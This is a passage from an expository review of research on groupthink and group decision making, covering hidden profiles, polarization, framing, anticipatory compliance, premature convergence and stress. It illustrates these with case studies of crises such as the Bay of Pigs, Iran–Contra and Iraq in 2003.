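Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argued that groups tend to leave out the facts they most need. This happens partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has a 0.3 chance of mentioning it. If only one member knows it, it comes up with probability 0.3. If all four members of a group know it, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so it comes up with probability 0.76. In a group of twelve, a fact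 that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, while a fact that one person knows still has a chance of only 0.3.

Stasser and Titus added a second bias to this model. People more easily recall facts that support the option they prefer, and they expect each member to argue for their own preference. The discussion therefore leans towards the option most members preferred before it began.

To test the model, Stasser and Titus used a task that researchers now call a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. Groups of four students at Miami University chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read all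 of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A, although they could have combined their information by talking and the researchers had warned them that their colleagues might have different information.

The discussions did little to correct the members' first impressions. In some groups the facts made B look best to everybody. In others the researchers split the facts so that some members would favour B and some C, expecting the disagreement to bring out more information, but these groups chose A no more often. All seven groups that chose A despite the split information had at least two members who preferred A from the start. Afterwards the students remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had read these at the start. They did not remember significantly more of its faults, which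 their colleagues could have told them about.

Later research has confirmed that unshared facts matter. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the combined studies showed a correlation of 0.56 between how much of its unique information a group pooled and how well it decided. The correlation between how far the discussion focused on such information and how well the group decided was only 0.25. Mentioning each fact at all seems to matter more than dwelling on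 it.

Even a group that pools every fact may choose badly. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010), Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues gave people working alone a hidden profile about three applicants for a professorship. Some participants first read a list of facts that favoured the wrong applicant, wrote down their preference, and then read two more lists containing the remaining facts. They then had all the information they could have gained from a fully open discussion, but only 25 per cent chose the right applicant. Among people who received all three lists at once and formed no early preference, 78 per cent did. Of 15 groups that worked on the same task, one succeeded.

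Faulmüller and colleagues think the result arose because people examine a fact more closely when it contradicts their view, and so find more faults in it. They then calculated how often groups of three such people would choose correctly if they shared every fact. A majority vote would be right 16 per cent of the time. The group would be right 58 per cent of the time if everyone adopted the right answer as soon as one member saw it. These figures are rough because only 16 people worked alone in the crucial condition, but the experiment shows that people can fail to solve a hidden profile even when they have no colleagues to please.

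Knowing what colleagues think can make a group's decisions worse. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told some participants what the other members of their group supposedly preferred. Of these participants, 28 per cent solved the hidden profile, compared with 61 per cent of those who were told nothing about preferences. In another study, people working in pairs rated their partner more highly when the partner mentioned facts that supported the rater's own view. That gives members a mild reason to mention facts that others will agree with, even among strangers.

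Groups can decide badly without being cohesive, and cohesion may even help them decide well. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, describes an experiment in which groups had to identify the guilty suspect in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did better when members had different clues. These groups pooled their information, whereas the strangers mostly combined their opinions. This agrees with the finding that members of closer groups censor themselves less, and is a reason to think that Kennedy's new team was vulnerable in 1961 because its members hardly knew one another.

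The Bay of Pigs decision looks like a hidden profile in other ways too. The Joint Chiefs knew that they preferred the Trinidad site, and Colonel Hawkins knew that most of the brigade had no guerrilla training. But the students in these experiments had no reason to want the wrong candidate, while Bissell was heavily committed to the invasion and deliberately withheld Hawkins's warning about air support. The sampling model covers only facts that people leave out by accident, and people in governments and companies also leave out facts on purpose.

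### Group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a student at MIT, found that groups of management students recommended riskier choices than their members had separately. Other researchers soon found that groups whose members leaned towards caution became more cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported a similar shift in political attitudes. After discussion, French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more, and their unfavourable view of Americans became more unfavourable. This general pattern, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned, is called group polarization.

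One explanation, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed, is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Stasser and Titus give an example in which three people must choose between A and B. There are seven arguments for A and four for B, all equally good. Everyone knows the four arguments for B and the same four for A, and each person also knows one argument for A that the others don't. Each member therefore starts with five arguments against four and leans slightly towards A. Once they pool their arguments, the balance is seven to four, and they are all more confident, with good reason, because they know more.

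This example becomes a hidden profile if each member starts with only three of the arguments for A but still knows all four for B. Everyone then leans towards B. A full exchange would again reveal seven arguments for A and four for B, and should reverse the group's view. Stasser and Titus's experiment suggests that the exchange is usually incomplete and that members end up more convinced of B.

The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think they are at least as committed as their peers to what the group values. When they discover that the others feel just as strongly, they move a little further to stay ahead. Experimenters have produced some polarization by telling people one another's positions without any arguments. In a 1986 review, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes occur and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

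Polarization through arguments could occur even if Janis were wrong, since it works among strangers who feel no pressure. Polarization through social comparison is closer to his theory because it depends on members caring what the others think, but they compete to show their commitment rather than suppress doubts to keep the peace. Raven's "runaway norm", under which members of Nixon's circle tried to outdo one another, is an extreme form of this competition.

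Groups tend to polarize, but they do not always do so. In the missile crisis, discussion moved Kennedy and his brother away from an attack and towards the blockade. Polarization requires most of the new arguments to favour the side on which the group started, but Ball and Thompson had argued against an attack.

### Framing

In 1989 the management scholar Glen Whyte (not the William H. Whyte who coined "groupthink") proposed that many fiascos begin with the way group members see the choice. He drew on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published in 1979. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they will take risks to avoid a loss that they would not take to obtain a gain. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000, 92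 per cent preferred the gamble, even though its expected loss was 3,200.

Whyte argued that leaders with a troubled policy often see a similar choice between accepting a certain loss now and taking a gamble that may avoid the loss but could end much worse. If most members see the choice this way before they meet, most already prefer the gamble, and discussion pushes the group towards still more risk.

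Kennedy's position in April 1961 fits this description, since cancelling the invasion meant certain embarrassment while going ahead offered some chance of success. But anyone looking back can describe most crises as a choice between losses. The missile crisis fits equally well, and there the group chose the blockade over an immediate attack.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control the frame. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large group experiments on biases that can make foreign policy more warlike: favoring risk when facing losses, thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it (reactive devaluation), and readily assuming that an opponent's actions are deliberate (the intentionality bias). Groups were just as biased as individuals. Neither groups with a hierarchy nor groups of equals reduced the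 bias significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

These results support Whyte's claim that people bring the bias into the group more than his claim that discussion amplifies it. The group does not remove the bias, but if discussion regularly amplified it, the groups should have been more biased than the individuals. Kertzer and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether psychological findings about individuals still hold for the small groups that make foreign policy, and for these biases they seem to.

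The formula for correlated errors helps explain the result on diversity. Members with different backgrounds may still share a bias that most people have, in which case adding a different sort of person does little to make the members' errors more independent. This can happen without any cohesion or pressure to agree, because each member has the bias before the meeting starts.

### Guessing what the leader wants

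In his study of the Iran–Contra affair, Paul 't Hart attributes the group's bad decisions to each member's relationship with the leader. In 1985 and 1986, President Reagan's government secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. National Security Council staff used some of the profits to support the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. Reagan's subordinates knew how much the hostages and the Contras mattered to him.

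John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, later described to Congress a clear example of anticipatory compliance, 't Hart's term for acting on the leader's presumed wishes. He testified that he had approved using the money for the Contras without telling the President because he was sure Reagan would have agreed, and because he wanted Reagan to be able to deny knowing about it.

Anticipatory compliance, unlike pressure from a directive leader, can happen when the leader says nothing or is not in the room, provided that subordinates depend on him and think they know his wishes. They need not like one another or hold a meeting. The failed tests of cohesion therefore do not count against this mechanism. The experiments on directive leaders do not test it either, because those leaders had no lasting power over the students, and the students had no past experience of what the leaders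 wanted.

In the Iran-Contra affair, Secretary of State George Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger both told Reagan that they opposed the arms sales. The sales continued, and the staff who ran them kept much of the detail from both men. Insulating the operation from its critics probably did as much harm as the subordinates' eagerness to please.

Janis described groups that want to escape a painful choice. 't Hart also described collective over-optimism, in which members see a chance of great success and pay little attention to what might spoil it. The arms sales, for example, promised both the return of the hostages and a new relationship with Iran. If 't Hart is right, Janis's emphasis on stress leaves out groups that deliberate badly because they are excited by an opportunity. But 't Hart's evidence comes from case studies, which are open to hindsight bias, and Choi and Kim's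 more confident work teams reported better results.

### Stopping the search early

Members of a group may also converge on one option before they know enough about the others. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, investigated whether this can happen when everyone reasons well and shares everything. They set up an imaginary hiring market with ten managers and ten groups of candidates. In each round, every manager hired someone from one group and learned whether the hire succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others also saw all their colleagues' results.

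Gao and Bai first ran this as a computer simulation with managers who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. When one group of candidates was better than the rest, managers who shared results found it about 170 rounds sooner, out of 1,000, and had 2.1 per cent more successes than managers working alone. When all the groups were equally good, managers working alone made about a tenth of their hires from each group. Those who shared results made more than half of their hires from a few groups and hired from some of the others less than 1 per cent of the time.

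The cause is early luck. Suppose that candidates from every group succeed half the time, but the first four from one group produce one success and three failures. A manager who started with no opinion would estimate that group's success rate at one in three and would tend to hire elsewhere. The estimate then stays low because nobody collects the results that would correct it. Managers who share their results all see the same bad start and neglect the same group, whereas managers working alone have different runs of luck and neglect different groups. Gao and Bai varied the number of managers, their initial beliefs and how they chose. More exploration weakened the effect but did not remove it.

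They then gave the task to 2,000 people recruited online, who played 50 rounds for real bonuses. Sharing again helped when one group of candidates was best, raising earnings by 17 per cent. When all the groups were equal, a single group made up more than half of the final hires in over 78 per cent of the connected markets. Language models in the managers' role converged even more strongly than the simulated managers. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the paper, reports the same pattern among hiring professionals.

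The simulation is better evidence than the human experiment that convergence needs no pressure to agree. Some participants said they had followed the others' choices, so imitation may account for part of the larger effect among people. The harm from converging also depends on the situation. When candidates were equally good, the connected managers had as many successes as the isolated ones. Convergence did harm the candidates whom nobody hired, and it distorted the managers' understanding of the market, since they behaved as if some groups were better when none was. Gao and Bai's managers also had many rounds to learn, whereas a president usually decides on an invasion once.

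Groups do worse when members share their choices but not their evidence. *Rational groupthink*, a mathematical study, considers people who repeatedly receive private evidence and see what the others choose. It proves that, under a standard assumption about the evidence, a group of any size learns more slowly than four people who show each other what they have seen. Once everyone is choosing the same thing, each person reasonably takes the others' choices to outweigh a little contrary evidence of his own, so he keeps choosing as before and the others learn nothing about his doubts. This would look much like self-censorship from outside, even though nobody is afraid to speak. Kennedy's advisers in 1961 were in a similar position when they could see that their colleagues were not objecting but did not know why.

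Rewards for staying together can also make a group stop looking for better options too soon. In *How collective reward structure impedes group decision making* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 150 people repeatedly chose which of four computer-controlled leaders to follow. The best leader paid 20 cents 80 per cent of the time, and a safer one paid 10 cents 90 per cent of the time. People playing alone, or in groups without a bonus, increasingly followed the best leader. When the researchers multiplied each payment by the number of players who arrived together, groups mostly settled on the safer leader.

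Ritter, Wang and colleagues warn that the payments themselves may explain this. If six players are following the safer leader, each can expect 54 cents a round. A player who switches alone to the best leader can expect 16 cents, although each could expect 96 if all six switched together. It therefore makes sense for each player to stay, even after the group knows which leader is best. Members of the same team later ran experiments with a bonus of only three cents and found no harm. The earlier experiment does show pressure to agree damaging a group's choice, but the pressure came from money, not affection or pride.

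### Too divided to decide

Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne, who also worked on the experiments with Kertzer, describe the opposite of groupthink in their 2016 book *The Polythink Syndrome*. In polythink, members have such different views of the problem and its solutions that the group cannot form a coherent policy. They fight over who has authority, leak to the press and give the leader conflicting accounts of the situation. The group then puts off the decision or accepts a compromise its factions can tolerate.

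One of Mintz and Wayne's cases is President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander, wanted about 40,000 more troops, while Vice President Joe Biden argued for a narrower mission against al-Qaeda. After about three months of argument, Obama sent 30,000 and announced at the same time that they would begin to leave in July 2011. Mintz and Wayne attribute this mixed policy to the divisions among his advisers. But a leader may also prefer a middle course after hearing a good debate, and the policy's disappointing results do not show which happened here. The evidence for polythink therefore has the same hindsight problem as the case studies of groupthink.

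Polythink is most likely where members feel little attachment to the group, so it does not depend on Janis's theory, but it does complicate his advice. A divided group may consider only a few options, as a close-knit one does, because each faction defends its own proposal and nobody works on the rest. Encouraging more dissent would not help such a group unless someone also had the authority to draw a conclusion.

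The Bay of Pigs plan shows some signs of polythink, because Kennedy's changes to it were a compromise between the State Department's fear of political damage and the CIA's wish for a landing that could succeed.

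## Do better deliberations lead to better outcomes in crises?

Laboratory studies have seldom shown that poor discussion leads to worse results. Political scientists have therefore scored real foreign policy decisions separately on the quality of the process and on the outcome. Careful decisions have tended to turn out better, but how much of the difference came from the care itself is much harder to establish.

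### Nineteen crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. They looked for seven signs of careless decision making that Janis and Leon Mann had proposed ten years earlier, which closely match the defects in the groupthink model. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and whether it had increased international conflict.

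Crises with more of the seven signs tended to end worse on both counts. As Esser points out, this supports one link in Janis's chain, between a defective process and a bad decision. It does not show that groupthink caused the defects, since a group may search badly for information because it is inexperienced or overworked.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the best-documented of the 19 cases, the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that new evidence made the sources behind its score look incomplete, and he questioned the study's conclusions and criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

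Changing one score in 19 would probably not have removed the overall pattern. Welch's criticism is more worrying for the other 18 cases, because if the sources on the most closely studied crisis were inadequate, the sources on the rest were probably worse. Random scoring errors would tend to hide a relation between process and outcome. Errors can create a false relation only if they are correlated with the outcome, for example if historians describe meetings more favorably when a success followed.

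### Structure, process and situation

In a 1996 study, Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow returned to the same 19 crises to ask where the careless decision making had come from. They found that it was associated with a lack of impartial leadership, a lack of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity. Janis had treated the last three as symptoms of groupthink. Because the study used the same cases, it adds detail to the earlier result but does not confirm it independently.

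Schafer and Crichlow (2002) then studied 31 new cases, all decisions made between 1975 and 1993, in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*. They scored the process from published case studies, while 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. The group's structure and the way it handled information both predicted how well a decision served national interests and whether the decision raised the level of conflict. Situational factors such as stress and shortage of time mattered very little to the outcome or to how well the group handled information.

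For their book, Schafer and Crichlow (2010), in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, expanded the set to 39 cases. Fulton (2010), a former diplomat who reviewed it, lists what they measured:

- 11 features of the situation, including the level of threat, allies' views and public opinion;
- 11 features of the group's structure, including similarity among members and the presence of gatekeepers;
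- 8 features of the process, including how well the group searched for information and surveyed its objectives;
- 7 traits of the leader, including self-confidence, need for power and distrust of others.

Structure and process again predicted outcomes, though some of the individual features did not. Only one of the 11 situational features had a statistically significant effect. That finding deserves little weight, because if none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 43 per cent chance of at least one such result at the usual 5 per cent threshold (1 − 0.95¹¹).

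Fulton reads the results as showing that distrust of other people's motives was the only leader trait that consistently harmed the process. Schafer and Crichlow also conclude that a self-confident leader with a strong need for power is more likely to get good results. That is hard to reconcile with Fodor and Smith's experiment, in which groups led by people with a strong need for power discussed fewer facts. Forcefulness may help a president running a bureaucracy more than it helps a student leading four classmates, but the evidence on presidents is limited because the trait data come from only nine leaders, and one unusual leader could change the result.

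Schafer and Crichlow recommend that leaders balance closeness with contrary opinions rather than make their groups less close. This advice is easier to reconcile with the failed experiments on cohesion than Janis's original claim is.

### What else could produce the pattern

Some crises are harder than others, and a hard crisis may produce both a confused discussion and a bad result. Suppose half of all crises are easy and half are hard. In easy crises, 80 per cent of groups deliberate well and 80 per cent get a good outcome, and in hard ones both figures are 20 per cent. Suppose also that, within each type, deliberating well makes no difference to the outcome. The groups that deliberated well would still succeed 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the others only 32 per cent. A researcher who could not tell easy crises from hard ones would find a clear relation between deliberation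 and outcome, even though deliberating well had no effect.

Schafer and Crichlow's results answer part of this objection. If stress or lack of time made some cases hard, those features should have predicted both poor discussion and poor results, but they predicted neither well. But a problem can also be hard because an opponent is determined to fight or because every available option is bad, and a scale for stress would not measure either.

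Hindsight is harder to deal with. The 1987 study used independent scores for process and outcome, so one person's opinion of a crisis couldn't determine both. But the people scoring the process almost certainly knew how the missile crisis and the Vietnam War had ended, as did the historians whose books they read.

Many of those books also drew on participants' memories. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (Nathan, 1992), Laurence Chang gives the example of Robert Kennedy's memoir, which claimed that the President had ordered the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey before the crisis and that officials had failed to carry out the order. Historians could not correct this until the government released the documents, which Barton Bernstein used in 1978 to show that the President had given no such order.

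Chang argues that even the documents leave scholars with the "view from Washington", because they record only what American officials knew. At their first meeting, Kennedy's advisers discussed several possible reasons for the Soviet deployment but not the defence of Cuba against an American invasion. Most Western historians dismissed that motive for years, until Soviet and Cuban officials began to talk. Someone scoring the group's search for information would have had trouble noticing this gap, because historians shared it.

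The number of cases is also small. A correlation of 0.6 between process and outcome would be strong for research of this kind, but in a study of 19 crises its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.83, so the true correlation could be weak or very strong. With 39 cases, the interval would narrow to between 0.35 and 0.77. Even that interval is too narrow, because the 39 cases came from only nine administrations, and decisions by the same president and staff are not independent.

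Despite these problems, the studies are some evidence that careful deliberation helps. The same result appeared in two mostly separate periods, with different experts rating the outcomes, and the evidence did not support the simplest versions of the rival explanation that the difficulty of the crises accounts for the result. But the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Who gives the advice

A group can follow a good procedure and still reach a warlike decision if most of its members already favoured force. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) used records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 to test how much this matters. They collected the records from seven libraries and archives and online, split each one by speaker, and coded every decision by hand.

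They also estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was, meaning how ready the person was to see force as useful and appropriate. They based the estimates on people's backgrounds and careers, not on what they said in the meetings, so a decision to use force could not by itself make the advisers look like hawks. Hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and presidents chose more confrontational policies when hawks dominated the discussion. This remained true after allowing for the president's own disposition.

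The result is harder to interpret because presidents choose whom to listen to. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. Jost and colleagues checked several ways such choices could have produced the pattern and still found that advisers had an effect. Their evidence is less vulnerable to hindsight than the earlier scores because it comes largely from records made at the time. However, it measures how confrontational a decision was, not how wise, and a hawkish group may be right that an opponent will back down.

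Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that experienced advisers cannot make up for an inexperienced leader. An experienced leader can monitor advisers more closely, and officials who expect questions gather information more carefully. Such a leader can also make better use of varied advice. Saunders adds that experience affects how strongly a leader prefers policies that appear certain. This suggests another limit to studies of procedure, because two presidents could hold the same meetings with the same people and only one might know which answers to distrust.

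Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) uses data from many countries and histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States to argue that leaders miscalculate less often when their institutions bring competing agencies into the discussion. But those institutions also give officials the means to punish a leader politically, so leaders who fear their own bureaucracies may prefer to know less. If so, some leaders choose poor deliberation, and teaching them about groupthink would do little to correct it.

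### The opponent decides too

Schafer and Crichlow acknowledge that they scored only one side of each crisis, although the outcome also depended on the other side. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel's *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (2025) studied both sides in a laboratory game with teams of five.

The game begins after one country has threatened another. The threatened country knows whether it is strong or weak, and each is equally likely. It can give in or fight. If it fights, the country that made the threat must back down or fight, without knowing how strong its opponent is. The threatened country should always fight if it is strong, and may bluff if it is weak.

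In the standard solution, which treats each country as a single rational player, the weak country bluffs just often enough that its opponent does equally well with either reply. Let *a* be the loss from backing down and *r* the amount that the country making the threat would win or lose in a fight. The weak country then bluffs with probability (*r* − *a*)/(*r* + *a*). If *r* is three times *a*, it should bluff half the time.

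The teams voted without discussion. Under majority rule, a team fought if at least three of its five members voted to fight. Under the other rule, it fought unless all five voted against. If each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of voting to fight, a team fights 16 per cent of the time under majority rule and 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) under the other rule. In practice, members and their opponents adjust to the rule, so the game's results differ from this calculation.

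The voting rule changed the results significantly, in the direction Kim and colleagues had predicted from a model in which team members can value the options slightly differently. The standard solution predicted the choices of weak countries and their opponents less accurately than assuming they chose at random. Teams were more likely than individuals to make the best choice given their opponents' behavior, but the outcomes of their games were no closer to the standard solution.

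The experiment separates deciding well from getting the result expected of rational players. Because the groups held no discussion, it also shows that a group's formal rule can matter on its own. But presidents and chief executives rarely let a vote bind them, and the laboratory participants did not face a war. Kim and colleagues' results therefore apply more to boards, unions and coalitions than to advisers around one leader.

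### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspectors then found no stockpiles of such weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

The Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that most of the main judgements in the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The committee blamed a collective presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and called the result "group think". Analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and played down contrary evidence. Their managers had not used the agencies' own procedures for challenging assumptions.

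The committee used "groupthink" more loosely than Janis did. The analysts worked in several large agencies, and many would not have known one another, so they were not a small cohesive group. They did not suppress all dissent either. In the estimate itself, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department's specialists doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Both were right, but the other agencies did not accept their arguments.

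Several other explanations fit the error better. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than American intelligence had believed, so analysts learned that finding little evidence could mean they had missed something. Saddam Hussein had also obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he did not want Iran to know how weak he was. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, argued that it was reasonable to infer from this that Saddam was hiding weapons, but that the analysts should have been much less certain. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, including France and Germany, also suspected that Iraq had such weapons, though they had no wish to agree with Washington.

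The analysts also depended on shared sources. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who was lying. German intelligence did not let the CIA question him before the war. His claims reached Washington in around a hundred reports, which together gave no more independent evidence than one report would have. Anyone discussing the reports could have asked how many sources they came from.

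The process behind the separate decision to invade Iraq was worse. The intelligence estimate came after Congress asked for it, when President George W. Bush's administration was already preparing for war. Richard Haass, a senior State Department official, recalled that when he raised doubts with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in July 2002, she told him that the President had in effect made up his mind. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, wrote in his memoir that he knew of no serious debate within the administration about how imminent the Iraqi threat was.

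Bush and his advisers look like an insulated group with a directive leader, but not a harmonious one. Schafer and Crichlow, quoted by Fulton, call the group "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". The State and Defense Departments fought over the war and its aftermath, so the group resembled the divided groups that Mintz and Wayne describe as much as Janis's close-knit ones. In Saunders's account, Bush's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse.

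A better process would probably not have revealed in 2002 that Iraq had no weapons. It might well have led the administration to reconsider in early 2003, when United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq for months without finding stockpiles. Its effect on the occupation is clearer. In May 2003 the American administrator in Baghdad, Paul Bremer, dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of armed men without work. Secretary of State Colin Powell later said that nobody had consulted him. Officials did not need secret intelligence to see the danger, and the plan's critics could have raised it if they had been included in a meeting.

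### The Gulf crisis of 1990–91

The political scientist Steve Yetiv found signs of groupthink in President George H. W. Bush's response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which had a good result. The journalist Bob Woodward's account, *The Commanders*, partly supports this view. On 5 August 1990, three days after the invasion, Bush told reporters that it "will not stand". Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was surprised to hear the President commit himself on television before his advisers had debated whether to fight for Kuwait. In the autumn Powell described to Bush the case for relying on sanctions, but did not say outright that he favoured it. Bush answered that there was not enough time politically.

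Even if this was groupthink, the United States and its allies drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about six weeks of war, with a ground offensive that lasted only 100 hours. They had overwhelming military superiority, the support of the United Nations and five months to assemble their forces while Saddam waited. Kennedy had no comparable advantages at the Bay of Pigs, because he had ruled out using American forces. Faults in a discussion that could ruin a weaker plan may therefore do little harm when a strong country has a limited aim.

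But the process may also have been better than Yetiv suggests. The elder Bush may have announced his goal too early and still questioned his generals closely about how to reach it. Saunders uses the same war as her example of an experienced president keeping control over his advisers. Several of them, including Dick Cheney, Powell and Paul Wolfowitz, served the younger Bush in 2003, so Saunders can compare two presidents who relied on many of the same people. The comparison is imperfect because expelling an army from Kuwait was much easier than governing Iraq, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the younger Bush's advisers less willing to tolerate risks. The elder Bush and his advisers also kept to their limited aim in 1991 and did not march on Baghdad.

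How good the result seems depends on when one judges it. In the spring of 1991 Saddam crushed uprisings that Bush had publicly encouraged, and for the next twelve years American aircraft patrolled Iraq's skies while sanctions impoverished its people. Experts might have rated the decision a triumph in 1992 but counted the second war among its harmful consequences by 2003.

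## What do time pressure and threat do to a group?

In a crisis, a group usually has little time, a mistake would do serious harm, and failure would damage the members' own standing. People call all three "stress", but they affect a discussion differently. In experiments, time pressure and threats to the group's reputation have often made decisions worse, whereas high stakes alone tend to make people more careful.

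### Three accounts of stress

According to Janis and Mann's 1977 theory of painful choices, people search carefully only if they see serious risks in every obvious course, hope to find a better one, and believe they have time to look for it. People who see no serious risk carry on as before or do whatever others recommend. Those who have lost hope of a better option fall into defensive avoidance, in which they put off the decision, leave it to somebody else, or talk themselves into the least bad choice. Those who still have hope but think time is running out become hypervigilant. They search frantically and seize on the first plan that seems to offer relief.

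If groupthink is defensive avoidance by a group, it comes more from losing hope of finding a better option than from lack of time. A group with weeks to spare could still fall into it if nobody expected to improve on the leader's plan. A hurried group that still hoped to find a better plan should look panicky rather than complacent.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, drew on earlier research to argue that threat narrows the information a person, group or organisation takes in and concentrates control in fewer hands. Both effects push them towards the response they know best. If the members of a group blame an outside enemy and expect to win, they draw together, support their leader and ignore unusual proposals. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, the group becomes less cohesive, dissent appears and the leader's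 position weakens. Staw and colleagues also suggested that threat, rather than cohesion, might set off groupthink, since all of Janis's cases involved an outside threat.

Those who proposed threat-rigidity theory did not think rigidity was always harmful, as Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out. A well-learned response suits a familiar danger but fails when the danger is new. The theory is less secure than its popularity suggests, because much of the evidence about individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of the later research by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), found that many users of the theory had not kept to its assumptions. The reviewers also think researchers still need to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigidity.

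Time pressure, tiredness and noise all increase what the psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls the "need for closure", the wish for a definite answer instead of continued uncertainty. Kruglanski and colleagues (2006), in *Groups as epistemic providers*, argue that groups with a strong need for closure press for uniform opinions, encourage autocratic leadership and reject dissenters. In 1991 Kruglanski and Donna Webster tested the claim about dissenters with groups of Israeli scouts choosing a campsite. The scouts rejected a dissenter, who was secretly working for the researchers, more strongly when they were short of time.

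High stakes can have the opposite effect. Kruglanski (2004), in *Interpersonal Consequences of the Closure Needs*, describes work by Carsten De Dreu and Sander Koole, who made negotiators accountable for their decisions or raised the cost of mistakes. Both changes made the negotiators less inclined to assume that a widely shared view must be right. In another experiment, tired people were worse at taking another person's point of view, except when their own results depended on that person.

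### Does control pass to the leader?

In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) tested whether threat concentrates control. They told each of 78 men at a US Navy technical school that he would work with a partner, whom he saw on video. The partner was either a lieutenant, who outranked him, or a seaman, whom he outranked. For each of 25 pairs of checkerboard patterns, the man judged which had more white, saw his partner's answer, which usually differed from his, and then gave a final answer. Some of the men expected the researchers to release tear gas into the room and believed that the team's score depended on their answers alone.

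Men paired with the lieutenant kept their own answer in 57 per cent of disagreements without the stress and 41 per cent under it. For men paired with the seaman, the figure fell from 73 to 60 per cent. Subordinates deferred more under stress, as Staw and colleagues would expect, but the senior men also gave way more often.

The experiment cannot show whether deferring led to worse decisions, because the patterns had no right answer. It also involved no discussion and combined a physical threat with extra responsibility. Even so, it suggests that a leader who wants advice in a crisis may be readier to listen just when subordinates are less willing to hold to their own views. Driskell and Salas cite a study of flight crews in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

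Stress may also make members think less about the team and more about themselves. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) found this effect in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, and teams whose members lost sight of the team performed worse. Once the researchers accounted for this loss of team perspective, stress had much less effect on performance. Kruglanski describes a similar result for conversation, in which speakers with enough time took account of what their listeners already knew and hurried speakers did not. A hurried adviser could easily fail to mention a vital fact because he forgets that the others don't know it.

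### A threat to the group's reputation

Turner and colleagues separated a threat to the group's standing from a shortage of time. In their first experiment, 180 students in groups of three had to help a factory team that was falling behind because an ageing worker could not keep up. The researchers gave half of the groups a shared label to make them cohesive and had the other groups list their differences. They also filmed some groups and told them that recordings of groups that worked badly would be shown in training courses at the university and in companies. They scored each group's solution from 1 to 7.

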